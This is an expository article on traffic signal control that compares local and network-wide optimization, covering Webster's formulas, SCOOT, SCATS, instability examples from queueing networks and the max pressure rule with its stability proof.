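# When locally optimizing controllers produce good or bad network-wide outcomes: the evidence from traffic signals

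## How traffic signals work and how their results are judged

A traffic signal lets crossing streams of vehicles take turns at an intersection. According to *The Use of Traffic Signals in Developing Cities* (Cannell and Gardner, 1996), the first one appeared in London in 1868. It ran on gas lamps and exploded, which ended the experiment for about fifty years. Three-coloured lights reached New York in 1918 and Britain in 1925. Signals reduce the number of vehicles that can pass through an intersection, but cities accept that loss for safety. Where two two-way roads cross, taking turns can cut the number of points where vehicles might collide from 64 to none.

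A large city runs thousands of traffic signals, and vehicles that leave one intersection soon arrive at another. The Australian state of Victoria had more than 4,000 sets of signals in 2018, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. Each set has a controller, a small roadside computer that switches the lights. A controller that empties its own queues quickly may only move them to the next intersection, or it may do what works best for the whole network. Engineers have proved theorems about when each outcome occurs, and have studied both in simulations and on real streets. Companies that run many AI agents side by side, each with its own task and a partial view of the work, now face the same question. Traffic signals are an older case with unusually good evidence.

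### One intersection

A *movement* is traffic going from one particular incoming road to one particular outgoing road. Where a two-way main road crosses a two-way side road, there are twelve movements, since each of the four ways in leads to three ways out. A *phase* is a set of movements that get green at the same time. (British engineers call this a "stage" and use "phase" for something slightly different.) The simplest arrangement at this crossing has two phases, one for each road. The *cycle* is one complete run through the phases, usually 40 to 120 seconds long, and the *green split* is the division of the cycle's green time among the phases.

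When a light turns green, the waiting queue crosses at a fairly steady rate, called the *saturation flow*. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American handbook for traffic engineers, defines it as the number of vehicles that could cross in an hour if the light stayed green for the full hour. A common round figure for one lane is 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. No real signal achieves that, because each change of phase includes some seconds, called the *lost time*, when no vehicle can use the intersection. The first drivers in the queue have to react and accelerate, and at the end of the green the intersection has to empty before cross traffic may enter.

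The *turning ratio* is the share of vehicles on a road that take a given exit at its end. If 900 vehicles an hour enter a road and the turning ratio for the right turn is 0.2, then 180 an hour will join the right-turn queue at the next signal. Turning ratios therefore determine how much of the traffic released by one controller joins each queue at the next.

### Webster's green split

Suppose the busiest lane on the main road carries 900 vehicles an hour, the busiest lane on the side road carries 450, and a queue in either lane would discharge at 1,800 an hour on green, which is its saturation flow. Dividing flow by saturation flow gives *flow ratios* of 0.5 and 0.25, so the main road needs a green light for at least half of every hour and the side road for at least a quarter. F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, whose 1958 method is still the textbook one, divided the green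 time in proportion to these ratios, which here means 2 to 1.

With equal saturation flows the traffic counts alone fix the answer, a shortcut that the University of Idaho's *Green Split Calculations* uses for its exercises. Otherwise they do not. If a narrow side road could discharge only 900 vehicles an hour, its flow ratio would also be 0.5 and it would deserve as much green as the main road, with half the traffic. (That pair would leave no room for lost time, so the queues would grow.)

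Webster also gave a formula for the cycle length that minimises delay, which the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* states as

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

where $L$ is the total lost time per cycle in seconds and $Y$ is the sum of the flow ratios. With 10 seconds of lost time and $Y = 0.75$, the cycle comes to 80 seconds. Taking off the lost time leaves 70 seconds of green, about 47 for the main road and 23 for the side road. At that split the main road could pass 1,050 vehicles an hour and the side road 525, so each carries about 86 per cent of what it could. Engineers call this percentage the *degree of saturation*, and a timing that makes it equal on competing approaches has the name *equisaturation*. The calculation uses only the traffic now arriving at this intersection, and a new timing can change that traffic by sending drivers down other streets.

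Cycle length matters because of lost time. On a 40-second cycle, the 10 lost seconds take up a quarter of the hour. The traffic needs all of the remaining three quarters, so the signal has no spare green time to clear the queue left by a random surge. Lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds raises the intersection's capacity from 1,575 to 1,650 vehicles an hour, but it also makes every red longer. If vehicles arrive at a steady rate, the average wait rises from about 18 seconds to about 25.

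### Three meanings of "local"

Engineers call a controller local for three reasons, and a system can be local in one respect and central in another. *Local information* means that the controller receives measurements only from the roads at its own intersection. *Local objective* means that its rule evaluates only the results there, such as the queues on its own approaches. *Local authority* means that equipment at the intersection, rather than a central computer, determines when the lights change.

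Under a **fixed-time plan**, the controller makes almost no decisions and has no live traffic information. An engineer works out the timings beforehand from average traffic counts, often for a whole district at once, using a program that searches for the least total delay. The timings can therefore be optimized for the network even though each controller only follows a schedule. The weakness of these plans is their data. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) wrote in *SCOOT* that in many towns the counts were sparse and months or years out of date.

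**Vehicle-actuated** signals are at the other end, and are local in all three respects when they run alone. Detectors in the road register approaching vehicles, and the green lasts until a long enough gap appears or the phase reaches its maximum length. The National Academies recommend running signals this way mostly where they are at least half a mile apart, or late at night. On busier streets, engineers put neighbouring signals on a common cycle and fix the *offset*, the lag between the start of green at one signal and at the next, so that a group of cars meets successive green lights. This leaves each controller with only partial control over its timing.

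SCOOT, which British government researchers developed with three signal companies in the 1970s, uses one computer to set every light in an area, based on detector readings from the whole area. But much of what the program optimizes is local to each junction. A few seconds before each scheduled light change, it decides whether to make the change slightly early, on time or slightly late, choosing the option that keeps the most heavily loaded approach at that junction furthest from saturation. In a network of 50 junctions, it makes some 6,000 of these decisions an hour. Once a cycle it also adjusts each junction's offset, comparing the total queues on just the adjoining streets. Only the cycle length is set for a group of junctions together, so that the busiest one runs at about 90 per cent saturation.

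In street surveys at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, SCOOT cut delay by an average of about 12 per cent compared with up-to-date fixed plans. Hunt and his co-workers established that their program, SCOOT, stayed close to the best offsets for each small group of streets around a junction. They thought it likely that a network made up of such groups would also be close to its own optimum, but they could not be certain. Much of the later research on local control has in effect examined when this is true.

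**SCATS**, a system from Sydney, divides control between regional computers and the controllers at each intersection. According to McCann's *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, the regional computers set the cycle, splits and offsets for groups of intersections, while the local controller may end a green early or skip a phase that nobody is waiting for. The regional computers use detector readings from across the group and are designed to equalize saturation on competing approaches, an objective similar to Webster's. SCATS now runs at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*.

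**Max pressure** is a rule that gives green to the phase with the longest queues behind it and the shortest queues ahead, after weighting for saturation flow. Each controller sets only its own intersection's signals and maximises a local quantity. The information it needs is also nearly local, consisting of queue counts from the roads entering and leaving the intersection, plus average turning ratios. Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, stresses how odd it is that such a local rule has a proved guarantee for the entire network under certain assumptions.

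Local control has practical advantages even where a central computer would do a little better. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists drawbacks of systems such as SCOOT and SCATS: communication and computing needs grow with the network, a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area, and methods that depend on forecasts get less reliable as the network grows or the forecast period gets longer.

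### Four ways to judge the result

The most basic test of a signal rule is whether queues stay bounded. Levin writes $x_{ij}(t)$ for the number of vehicles on road $i$ at time $t$ that will next enter road $j$, and calls a network *stable* if some finite number $\kappa$ exists with

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{(i,j)} \mathbb{E}\left[x_{ij}(t)\right] \le \kappa .$$

A network is stable if the expected number of vehicles in it, averaged over a long time, does not grow without limit. If two conflicting movements can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour and together bring more than 1,800 an hour, no timing can stop the queues from growing. *Feasible demand* is traffic that some timing, chosen with full knowledge, could serve without queues growing forever, and a rule is *throughput-optimal* if it keeps the network stable for every feasible demand. The test is demanding,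 but it does not distinguish a rule that keeps an average of 50 vehicles in the network from one that keeps an average of 5,000.

*Total delay* is the extra travel time that signals and other traffic cause, added up over everyone. It nearly equals the sum of queue lengths over time, since ten vehicles that stand still for six minutes lose one vehicle-hour between them. This is why the SCOOT program uses the average sum of the queues as its measure of inefficiency. The total doesn't show who waits, though. Smooth flow along a main road can mean longer waits for side-street drivers and for pedestrians trying to cross, so *the longest wait* should be measured separately. In light traffic, ordinary cycles limit it because every phase returns within a minute or two. Rules that pick phases in any order don't limit it unless an engineer adds a maximum.

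The last measure is *the traffic served once demand exceeds capacity*. Demand normally exceeds capacity in many city centres at rush hour. Stability doesn't help here because, as Levin points out, a throughput-optimal rule guarantees nothing about demand that no timing could serve. This traffic is also hard to measure, because a roadside count records the vehicles that got through, which may be far fewer than the vehicles that wanted to. Cannell and Gardner describe the extreme case, a survey taken during gridlock in which the counters reported almost no traffic on any approach. When queues fill whole roads and block the intersections behind them, the number of vehicles served can fall well below what the signals could otherwise pass.

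These measures can rank the same two controllers on the same street differently. Suppose the main road at the earlier crossing carries 1,620 vehicles an hour and the side road only 12, one every five minutes. Each turn for the side road stops the main road for 20 seconds, 10 of lost time and 10 of minimum green. Nine vehicles queue on the main road in that time. The queue then discharges at 0.5 vehicles a second while new ones arrive at 0.45 a second, so it takes three minutes to clear. Each interruption adds 900 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road, or a quarter of a vehicle-hour.

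Controller A gives the side road a turn whenever a vehicle arrives there. That makes twelve interruptions an hour and three vehicle-hours of delay. Controller B holds side-road traffic until three vehicles are waiting. It interrupts the main road only four times, at a cost of one vehicle-hour, and its side-road drivers lose another vehicle-hour between them, because in each group of three the first waits ten minutes and the second waits five. (The few seconds of changeover are small enough to ignore.)

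| Yardstick | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Queues stay bounded | Yes | Yes |
| Total delay in an hour | 3 vehicle-hours | 2 vehicle-hours |
| Longest wait | About 20 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Most main-road vehicles it could serve in an hour | 1,680 | 1,760 |

B has the lower total delay, but it leaves a driver on the side road waiting ten minutes. Both A and B keep queues bounded at this level of traffic. If 1,700 vehicles an hour arrived on the main road, however, its queue under A would grow by 20 vehicles an hour for as long as that demand lasted, while B would still keep up.

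## Sensible local rules that fail with capacity to spare

A queue at a single crossing keeps growing only if the controller gives it too little green for the arriving traffic, which an engineer can check by adding up flow ratios and lost time. Checking each intersection this way may not guarantee bounded queues across a network, even if no controller shows green to an empty road while vehicles wait on another. Around 1990, several researchers found small networks of servers in which every server has spare capacity and follows a reasonable rule, yet the queues grow without limit. Results from the 1970s had encouraged mathematicians to expect such networks to be stable, an expectation that Bramson (2021), in *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks*, calls "overly rosy".

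### Clearing one queue before starting the next

One of the first examples came from factories. Kumar and Seidman (1990), in *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, considered machines that each process several types of part and pass the parts on to one another. Under a *clearing policy*, a machine processes one type until none are waiting, then switches to another. A traffic signal follows this policy if it holds a green until the queue has gone.

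A machine or an intersection on its own does well under this rule. Longer queues produce longer runs, so the time lost at each change becomes a smaller share of the total. *Delays at signalised intersections with exhaustive traffic control* (2014) proves that, for a single intersection, the all-red periods don't affect whether queues stay bounded.

Kumar and Seidman proved that in some networks with loops every clearing policy is unstable. In a network with loops, the flows do not all run the same way. For example, some parts visit machine 1 before machine 2, and others visit machine 2 first. The instability comes from *starvation*. While one machine works through a long run of one type, another receives nothing and stands idle, and it cannot make up that time later. This can happen even when switching takes no time.

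### A worked example

Rybko and Stolyar (1992), in *Ergodicity of Stochastic Processes Describing the Operation of Open Queueing Networks*, found a similar failure in about the simplest network with a loop, where two types of job visit two stations in opposite orders. They proved that queues stay bounded if each station has less work than it can do and takes jobs in order of arrival. They also gave a simple priority rule under which queues do not stay bounded. Researchers still use the network as a test case, for instance in *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026), where each server is busy 95 per cent of the time on average.

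The instability can occur at loads well below 95 per cent. The two stations are West and East. One eastbound job and one westbound job arrive per unit of time. Eastbound jobs visit West, then East, and westbound jobs visit East, then West. A job's first step takes 0.1 units of time and its last step takes 0.6, so each station receives 0.7 units of work per unit of time and has 30 per cent spare capacity. The demand is feasible, because a fixed schedule that gave a seventh of each station's time to first steps and the rest to last steps could handle 1.43 jobs of each type per unit of time.

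Suppose instead that both stations give priority to last steps, interrupting a first step if necessary. The rule seems sensible because it finishes old jobs before starting new ones. The network starts with $M$ eastbound jobs waiting at West and no other jobs.

West gets through first steps at 10 per unit of time, far faster than East can finish the jobs. East therefore has last steps to do from almost the first moment, and completes one every 0.6 units. The number of eastbound jobs in the network at time $t$ is the starting backlog, plus arrivals, minus completions:

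$$N(t) = M + t - \frac{t}{0.6} = M - \tfrac{2}{3}t .$$

It reaches zero at $t = 1.5M$. Until then East has no time for first steps, so every westbound job that arrives has to wait, and $1.5M$ of them are waiting when the last eastbound job leaves. By then West has done 0.1 units of work on each of $2.5M$ eastbound jobs and been idle for five sixths of the time.

The network is now in its starting state, except that the directions are swapped and the backlog is 1.5 times as large. With $M = 80$, the run goes as follows.

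| Time | Eastbound jobs in the network | Westbound jobs in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 300 | 180 | 0 |
| 570 | 0 | 270 |
| 975 | 405 | 0 |

The rule creates a limit that cannot be seen from either station's workload. While East works on last steps it sends nothing to West, so West has no last steps to do, and the same holds the other way round. The two stations therefore never do last steps at the same time, and in effect share a single server for them. Last steps bring in $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ units of work per unit of time, which is 20 per cent more than a single server can handle. More generally, if a last step takes $m$ units of time, the backlog is multiplied by $m/(1-m)$ at each handover, which exceeds 1 exactly when $2m > 1$.

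This kind of analysis is complete for networks of two stations. Gamarnik and Hasenbein (2018), in *Instability in Stochastic and Fluid Queueing Networks*, showed that every rule that never leaves a station idle while work is waiting there will keep departures level with arrivals if a single quantity, $\rho^*$, is at most 1, and that at least one such rule will fail to do so if $\rho^*$ is greater than 1.

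The problem can be avoided if one job of each type always arrives at the same instant. Both first steps then end together, each station receives a last step, and both finish with time to spare. If one job arrives slightly late, the stations start taking turns. Kumar and Seidman found that clearing policies are fragile in the same way, because certain exact starting conditions keep the queues bounded but small disturbances may destabilize them. In the worked example, a clearing policy gives the same table as the priority rule because East, once it starts on the eastbound queue, does not empty it until time $1.5M$.

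Switching to another simple rule does not always prevent instability. Serving jobs in order of arrival is safe in Rybko and Stolyar's network, but Bramson notes that some other networks are unstable under it when jobs at the same station need different average times. His own paper shows that serving the newest job first can also fail. His network has an extra station in the middle of each route, and new jobs arrive in tight bunches with long gaps between them. Half-finished jobs leave the middle station steadily, so they have nearly always reached the final station more recently than the bunch of fresh jobs waiting there. Serving the newest first therefore in effect gives priority to last steps. Max pressure avoids this failure because it also counts the queue ahead, so westbound jobs piling up at East while West stood empty would soon take priority.

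### From two stations to two intersections

Suppose two signals, West and East, stand at either end of a street in a country that drives on the right. Eastbound drivers reach West from the north, turn left onto the street and go straight on at East. Westbound drivers reach East from the south, turn left onto the street and go straight on at West. At each signal, the drivers turning left cross the path of those going straight, so the two streams need separate phases.

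Suppose 1,080 vehicles an hour travel each way, and the straight-on movement has one lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. Its flow ratio is 0.6, as in the example. With three lanes, the turning movement has a flow ratio of 0.2 rather than 0.1, but the growth factor is still 1.5 because it depends only on the last step. Each signal then needs to be green 80 per cent of the time. If both controllers hold each green until the queue has gone, a backlog of 80 vehicles on one side becomes 120 on the other after about seven minutes, and 405 after 54 minutes.

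Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, simulated a pair of intersections of this kind, with 1,100 vehicles an hour entering on each of two routes and five seconds to change from one stream to another. Their clearing rule is stable and optimal at either intersection alone, but when the two were connected, the queues grew without limit. The lights stayed green for streets whose queues had already cleared, while the other streets received no vehicles, from the 20th to the 45th second and again from the 70th to the 130th.

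On real streets, lost time would change this result little, since the signals in the example switch only about once per row of the table. Road length matters more. A queued vehicle takes up roughly seven metres, so a 300-metre lane holds about 43, and most of the backlog would have to wait outside the joining street. The instability would remain, because West would stop releasing vehicles when the street filled, but East would still have a constant supply of them and would keep the westbound drivers at red. The queues outside would then reach other intersections, which the example leaves out.

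The example also has no maximum green time, unlike an ordinary vehicle-actuated signal, so some drivers would have waited at a red light for more than 20 minutes.

Every road network has loops, as Lämmer and Helbing argue, because a driver can always get from one intersection to another and back. But the instability also needs two heavy streams that cross the same intersections in opposite orders, each taking more than half of the green time at its second signal, and not much other traffic. In most places, vehicles from other streets would keep the idle signal supplied. The example is therefore less useful as a forecast for a typical city than as evidence against testing decentralized signals only at isolated intersections or on one-way networks, where this fault cannot appear. Lämmer and Helbing complain that many proposals had been tested only in those settings.

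### Adding a supervisor to each controller

Kumar and Seidman also proposed a supervisor that will stabilize any scheduling policy. Each machine keeps its local rule, but the supervisor cuts off very long runs and keeps a separate priority queue for part types with large backlogs. Each machine can do this without a central computer, and an engineer can adjust how often the supervisor intervenes.

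In the worked example, suppose the supervisor at East steps in when 30 westbound jobs are waiting. Clearing them takes East a little over 3 units of time and gives West 20 units of work. Both stations then have last steps to do at the same time, which could not happen under the original rule.

Lämmer and Helbing built a signal controller on this plan. Its local optimizer gives green to the stream $i$ with the highest priority

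$$\text{priority}_i = \frac{n_i}{r_i + g_i + a_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of vehicles the controller expects to serve, $r_i$ is what remains of the changeover time, and $g_i$ is the green time needed to clear those vehicles. The term $a_i$ is a penalty for abandoning the stream that now has green, and is zero for that stream. The priority is roughly vehicles served per second. The count includes vehicles still on their way, so a platoon that will arrive just as the queue clears raises the priority and may get through without stopping. The forecast can't reach far. Lämmer and Helbing put its limit at about twice the travel time between neighbouring signals, or 30 to 40 seconds on a typical street, because anything later depends on what the neighbouring lights do next. They point out that a central computer that responds to live traffic faces the same limit.

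The second part, the stabilizer, adds a stream to a list when the number of vehicles expected on it exceeds a critical value. The controller serves the listed streams in the order they joined before it returns to the optimizer. A stream leaves the list when its queue has cleared or it has used up a maximum green. The critical value falls the longer a stream has gone unserved and reaches zero at a limit $T^{\max}$, which guards against excessively long reds. The other setting, the desired service interval $T$, must be at least $L/(1-Y)$, with $L$ and $Y$ as in Webster's formula. For the crossing in the first section, this minimum is 40 seconds, the cycle that left no green to spare.

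They first tested the controller at one intersection with four streams, only one of which could have green at a time. Two streams were on two-lane main streets, and two were on side streets with 180 vehicles an hour each. With $T$ at 120 seconds and $T^{\max}$ at 180, the stability condition held up to $Y = 0.83$. They compared the controller with a fixed 120-second cycle that set green times in proportion to demand.

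| Controller | Result with steady arrivals |
|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | Shorter queues than the fixed cycle in light traffic, unstable above $Y = 0.6$ |
| Stabilizer alone | Stable throughout, longer queues than the fixed cycle |
| Both together | Stable, with shorter queues than the fixed cycle throughout |

The optimizer failed here, without any loop being involved, because it favoured the main streets, where it could serve more vehicles per second in the short run, and gave the side streets too little green time. The combined controller also did better than the fixed cycle when vehicles arrived in random platoons.

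With the same inflows, the combined controller kept the queues bounded at the pair of intersections where the clearing rule had failed. It served every stream once in each 120-second interval, and it ended a green for vehicles on their second step once enough new vehicles were waiting at the same signal.

The largest test was a grid of nine by nine intersections with uneven road lengths and lane counts. At each intersection, 80 per cent of drivers went straight on and 10 per cent turned each way. Queues were substantially shorter under the controller than under a fixed 90-second cycle up to a total inflow of 18,700 vehicles an hour. Above that, the first intersections were over capacity and queues grew under both. The comparison somewhat favours the new controller, because the fixed plan had random offsets, which a city would normally coordinate. The model also left out the most damaging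 effect of long queues, because it assumed that a full road never blocks the intersection behind it.

A later working paper by Helbing and Lämmer compares their control method with an adaptive controller of the kind then in use, in a simulation of Dresden's city centre. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of their research puts the reduction in delay at 10 to 30 per cent.

Lämmer and Helbing argued that the controller should be stable in any network where a fixed-time plan with cycle $T$ would be. Their argument adds up the green time that each stream needs at one intersection, taking average arrivals as given. It does not account for the surges of traffic that pass between signals around a loop, which made the clearing rule fail. Le, Kovács and colleagues (2013) accordingly wrote in *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* that the approach was supported only by heuristic arguments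 and had no formal proof of stability. They did prove stability for their own controller, a version of max pressure.

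## The max pressure rule and the proof that it keeps queues bounded

Le and colleagues adapted a rule from radio communications. In a packet radio network, stations pass small blocks of data, called packets, from one to the next until each reaches its destination. Stations that transmit at the same time can interfere with each other, so only certain sets of links can work at once, just as only certain movements at an intersection can have green together. A packet that gets through joins the queue at the next station.

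Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides (1992), in *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, studied how to choose which links in a network to switch on. They found a rule that keeps the network stable at given arrival rates if any other rule can. As Al Asif and colleagues describe it, the rule favours links with the largest gap between the queue at the sending station and the queue at the receiving one. It needs no advance knowledge of how much data will arrive.

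Dai and Lin (2005), in *Maximum Pressure Policies in Stochastic Processing Networks*, extended the idea to chip factories, data switches and call centres. They proved that, under a mild assumption about the network's structure, their rules reach the highest throughput a planner could calculate in advance. They called the rules "semilocal" because each server needs to know the lengths of the queues it can serve and of those immediately downstream. Lin (2005), in *Dynamic Control in Stochastic Processing Networks*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, says that downstream queue lengths are easy to get in many factories but may be a problem elsewhere. Lin left open whether a purely local rule could have the same guarantee.

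Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues, in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), and Pravin Varaiya of Berkeley then independently adapted the idea to traffic signals. Most later work follows Varaiya's 2013 version. Neither could copy the radio rule unchanged, because drivers choose their own routes, whereas a radio network chooses the route of each packet. A station can also send nothing over a link when the queue at the far end is longer, but a green signal releases vehicles on every movement in the phase, including those heading for a longer queue.

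### The rule, step by step

Time is divided into short steps. At the start of each step, every controller counts the vehicles on the roads that enter and leave its intersection, grouped by the road they will enter next. As before, $x_{ij}(t)$ is the number of vehicles on road $i$ that will next enter road $j$, including those still moving towards the signal. The average turning ratio from road $j$ to road $k$ is $p_{jk}$.

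The controller first gives each movement a weight, which is its own queue minus the average queue that its vehicles would join:

$$w_{ij}(t) = x_{ij}(t) - \sum_k p_{jk}\, x_{jk}(t).$$

If road $j$ leads out of the area, there is nothing to subtract. The controller then works out the pressure of each phase $\phi$ by multiplying each weight by the movement's saturation flow $c_{ij}$ and adding up the movements that the phase serves:

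$$P_\phi(t) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\phi} c_{ij}\, w_{ij}(t).$$

Finally, it gives green to the phase with the highest pressure until the next step. It can break ties in any way.

Suppose two one-way streets cross, and all traffic goes straight. On the north–south street, 12 vehicles are waiting and 10 are on the road ahead. On the east–west street, 8 are waiting and 1 is on the road ahead. The weights are $12-10=2$ and $8-1=7$. With equal saturation flows, the east–west street gets the green light although its queue is shorter.

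A controller that served the longest queue would choose the north–south street. The table shows both choices if five vehicles cross during the step and nothing else moves. The last column is the sum of the squares of the four queues, which the proof uses.

| | North–south queue | Road ahead of it | East–west queue | Road ahead of it | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 12 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 309 |
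| North–south gets green | 7 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 339 |
| East–west gets green | 12 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 289 |

Each row has the same 31 vehicles in the network. Serving the longest queue moves five of them to the back of another queue that is already long.

The turning ratios matter when the road ahead has several exits. Suppose that 8 of the 10 vehicles ahead on the north–south street are waiting to go straight on and 2 are waiting to turn. If three quarters of drivers there go straight on, the controller subtracts $0.75\times 8+0.25\times 2=6.5$ instead of 10, and the weight rises from 2 to 5.5. Saturation flows can also change which street gets green. In the original example, if the north–south street had four lanes and the east–west street had one, their pressures would be in the ratio 8 to 7, so the north–south street would get green.

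Al Asif and colleagues explain that the time step in the usual model should equal the time a vehicle needs to drive the length of the road in free-flowing traffic. With a shorter step, the model releases vehicles that could not yet have reached the stop line, while a longer one misses vehicles that enter and leave the road within the same step. In light traffic, though, a step of this length can make greens too long.

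### Which demands any signal timing could serve

The guarantee concerns feasible demand, which needs an exact definition. Let $d_j$ be the average number of vehicles that enter the area on road $j$ in one step. Let $f_j$ be the average number that road $j$ has to carry, including vehicles that arrive from other roads:

$$f_j = d_j + \sum_i f_i\, p_{ij}.$$

Over a long period, a signal timing gives each movement $(i,j)$ green for some share $\bar s_{ij}$ of the time. Conflicting movements cannot overlap, so the only possible sets of shares are mixtures of the allowed phases, such as 60 per cent of one phase and 40 per cent of another. A demand is feasible if some mixture satisfies

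$$f_i\, p_{ij} < c_{ij}\, \bar s_{ij}$$

for every movement. The left side is the traffic that wants to make the movement, and the right side is the most that the movement can pass. The *capacity region* is the set of all demands that satisfy this condition, together with the demands at its edge, where the two sides may be equal.

For example, suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour enter on a main road and 70 per cent go straight on to the next signal. A side road brings in another 400, and half of them turn towards the same signal. The road to that signal therefore carries $700+200=900$ vehicles an hour. If they all go straight on there, with a saturation flow of 1,800, they need green for half the time. A cross street with 720 vehicles an hour and the same saturation flow needs green for another 40 per cent, so the signal can serve both. If the cross street carried 900 vehicles an hour, demand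 would be at the limit of what the signal can serve, and with more than 900 it would exceed that limit.

No rule can stabilize a network when demand is outside the region. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues prove this even for controllers that know every future arrival. Inside the region, a fixed-time plan can also keep the queues bounded, as Levin points out, but an engineer would have to know the demand in advance to calculate it.

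Max pressure provably keeps the network stable, in the sense defined in the first section, for every feasible demand, and it does not need the demand as an input.

### The proof: from total queue to squared queues

To prove this, one might try to show that the total number of vehicles tends to fall whenever it is high. But the total changes only when vehicles enter or leave the area. A green in the middle of the network moves vehicles from one queue to another and leaves the total as it was, so the total cannot distinguish a good phase from a bad one. The proof instead tracks the sum of the squared queues,

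$$V(t) = \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}(t)^2 .$$

Mathematicians call a quantity used this way a *Lyapunov function*. It falls when vehicles move from a long queue to a sufficiently shorter one, as in the last row of the table, and rises when they move to a queue of similar length or longer.

If a queue of length $x$ changes by $\delta$ in one step, its square changes by

$$(x+\delta)^2 - x^2 = 2x\delta + \delta^2 .$$

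Only so many vehicles can cross an intersection in one step, and the model assumes that arrivals from outside have a finite variance. The sum of the $\delta^2$ terms over the network therefore has an average below some constant, however long the queues are. Only the $2x\delta$ terms grow with the queues.

Take the queue on road $j$ that is waiting to enter road $k$. Let $s_{jk}$ be 1 if this movement has green in the current step and 0 if it has red. During a green the queue loses $c_{jk}$ vehicles, if it has that many. If it has fewer, the error from writing $c_{jk}$ anyway is bounded, because it only arises when the queue is short, and the constant can absorb it. The queue gains a share $p_{jk}$ of the vehicles that enter road $j$, which come either from outside or from greens at the intersection upstream. Given the current queues, the expected change in $V$ is therefore at most

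$$K + 2\sum_{(j,k)} x_{jk}\, p_{jk}\, d_j \;+\; 2\sum_{(j,k)} x_{jk}\Big( p_{jk}\sum_i c_{ij}s_{ij} - c_{jk}s_{jk}\Big),$$

where $K$ is a constant. No controller can influence the first two terms. The last one depends on every signal in the network.

### How a network-wide sum becomes a set of local ones

In that last sum, the terms are arranged by queue, and each queue depends on two signals, the one that empties it and the one that fills it. The proof rearranges the same terms by green light. A green for movement $(i,j)$ shortens one queue, which contributes $-c_{ij}x_{ij}$. It also lengthens the queues on road $j$, which contributes $+c_{ij}\,p_{jk}x_{jk}$ for each exit $k$. Added together, these come to $-c_{ij}w_{ij}$, so the whole sum equals

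$$-2\sum_{(i,j)} c_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,w_{ij}(t) \;=\; -2\sum_{n} P_n(t),$$

where $P_n$ is the pressure of the phase that has green at intersection $n$. The change in congestion across the network is now a sum with one term for each intersection, plus terms that no signal affects. Each intersection's term depends only on its own phase and on queues that its controller can count.

The network total is the sum of the controllers' pressures, so it is largest when each controller maximizes its own. Controllers could not raise it further by exchanging plans. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues prove this as a separate lemma before the stability proof.

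Adding a second intersection, B, to the earlier example shows this. The 10 vehicles on the road that north–south drivers would enter from the first intersection, A, are now waiting at B, where they compete with 6 vehicles on a cross street. Both of B's queues lead out of the area. With equal saturation flows, the total pressure for each vehicle that a green releases is as follows.

| | B serves the queue of 10 | B serves the queue of 6 |
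|---|---|---|
| A serves north–south | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| A serves east–west | 7 + 10 = 17 | 7 + 6 = 13 |

Serving the east–west street adds 5 to the total whatever B does, and serving the queue of 10 adds 4 whatever A does, so the best combination is the best choice at each.

This works because A subtracts B's queue from its own. If each controller instead maximized its own queue times the saturation flow, the total would still split into one term per intersection, but it would no longer describe the change in $V$, because it would omit the vehicles that each green adds to the next queue. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an *externality*. The subtracted term works like a charge for that cost, at a rate set by the length of the receiving queue. This also explains the turning ratios in the formula, which Levin says are not obvious from intuition alone.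 A vehicle released onto road $j$ lengthens the queue for exit $k$ with probability $p_{jk}$, so the charge has to be an average of the queue lengths weighted by those probabilities.

The split also requires that any phase at A can run alongside any phase at B. Radio networks don't meet this condition, because a transmission at one station can block a transmission at another. Le and colleagues note that the radio version of the rule can therefore require a prohibitive amount of computing, while on roads each intersection can work out its own part. A full road between A and B would also break the condition, because the phase at B would then determine whether a green at A could move any vehicles.

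Maximizing the total pressure is not exactly the same as making $V$ fall as fast as possible, because the rule ignores the $\delta^2$ terms, which the proof put into the constant. If each green in the example releases five vehicles, the best combination in the table lowers $V$ by 95, but because of these terms, so does the combination where A serves north–south and B serves the queue of 10. If every queue were ten times as long, the two combinations would lower $V$ by 1,625 and 1,175. The $\delta^2$ terms matter only when queues are short, so ignoring them cannot make the network unstable.

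### From one step to a bounded average

To show that the total pressure is high enough to outweigh the arrivals, the proof then compares max pressure with a fixed plan that nobody needs to know. Since the demand is strictly inside the capacity region, some fixed plan could serve it even if slightly more traffic entered on every road. Suppose this plan gives each movement only the green time that the larger traffic would need and leaves the rest unused. With only the real traffic, the plan would shorten every long queue by at least some small average amount, say $\varepsilon/2$ vehicles per step.

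At each intersection, the plan's average pressure is a weighted average of the pressures of individual phases. An average cannot exceed the highest value, and max pressure always chooses the phase with the highest value. (Unused time has zero pressure, so this comparison is simplest if a controller may show red to everyone when all of its phases have negative pressure.) Max pressure therefore does at least as well as the plan in every step, whatever the queues are. Writing $X(t)$ for the total number of vehicles, the expected change satisfies

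$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(t+1)-V(t)\mid x(t)\big] \le K - \varepsilon X(t).$$

If $K$ were 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ were 2, $V$ would tend to fall whenever more than 5,000 vehicles were in the network, though it could still rise by chance in any particular step.

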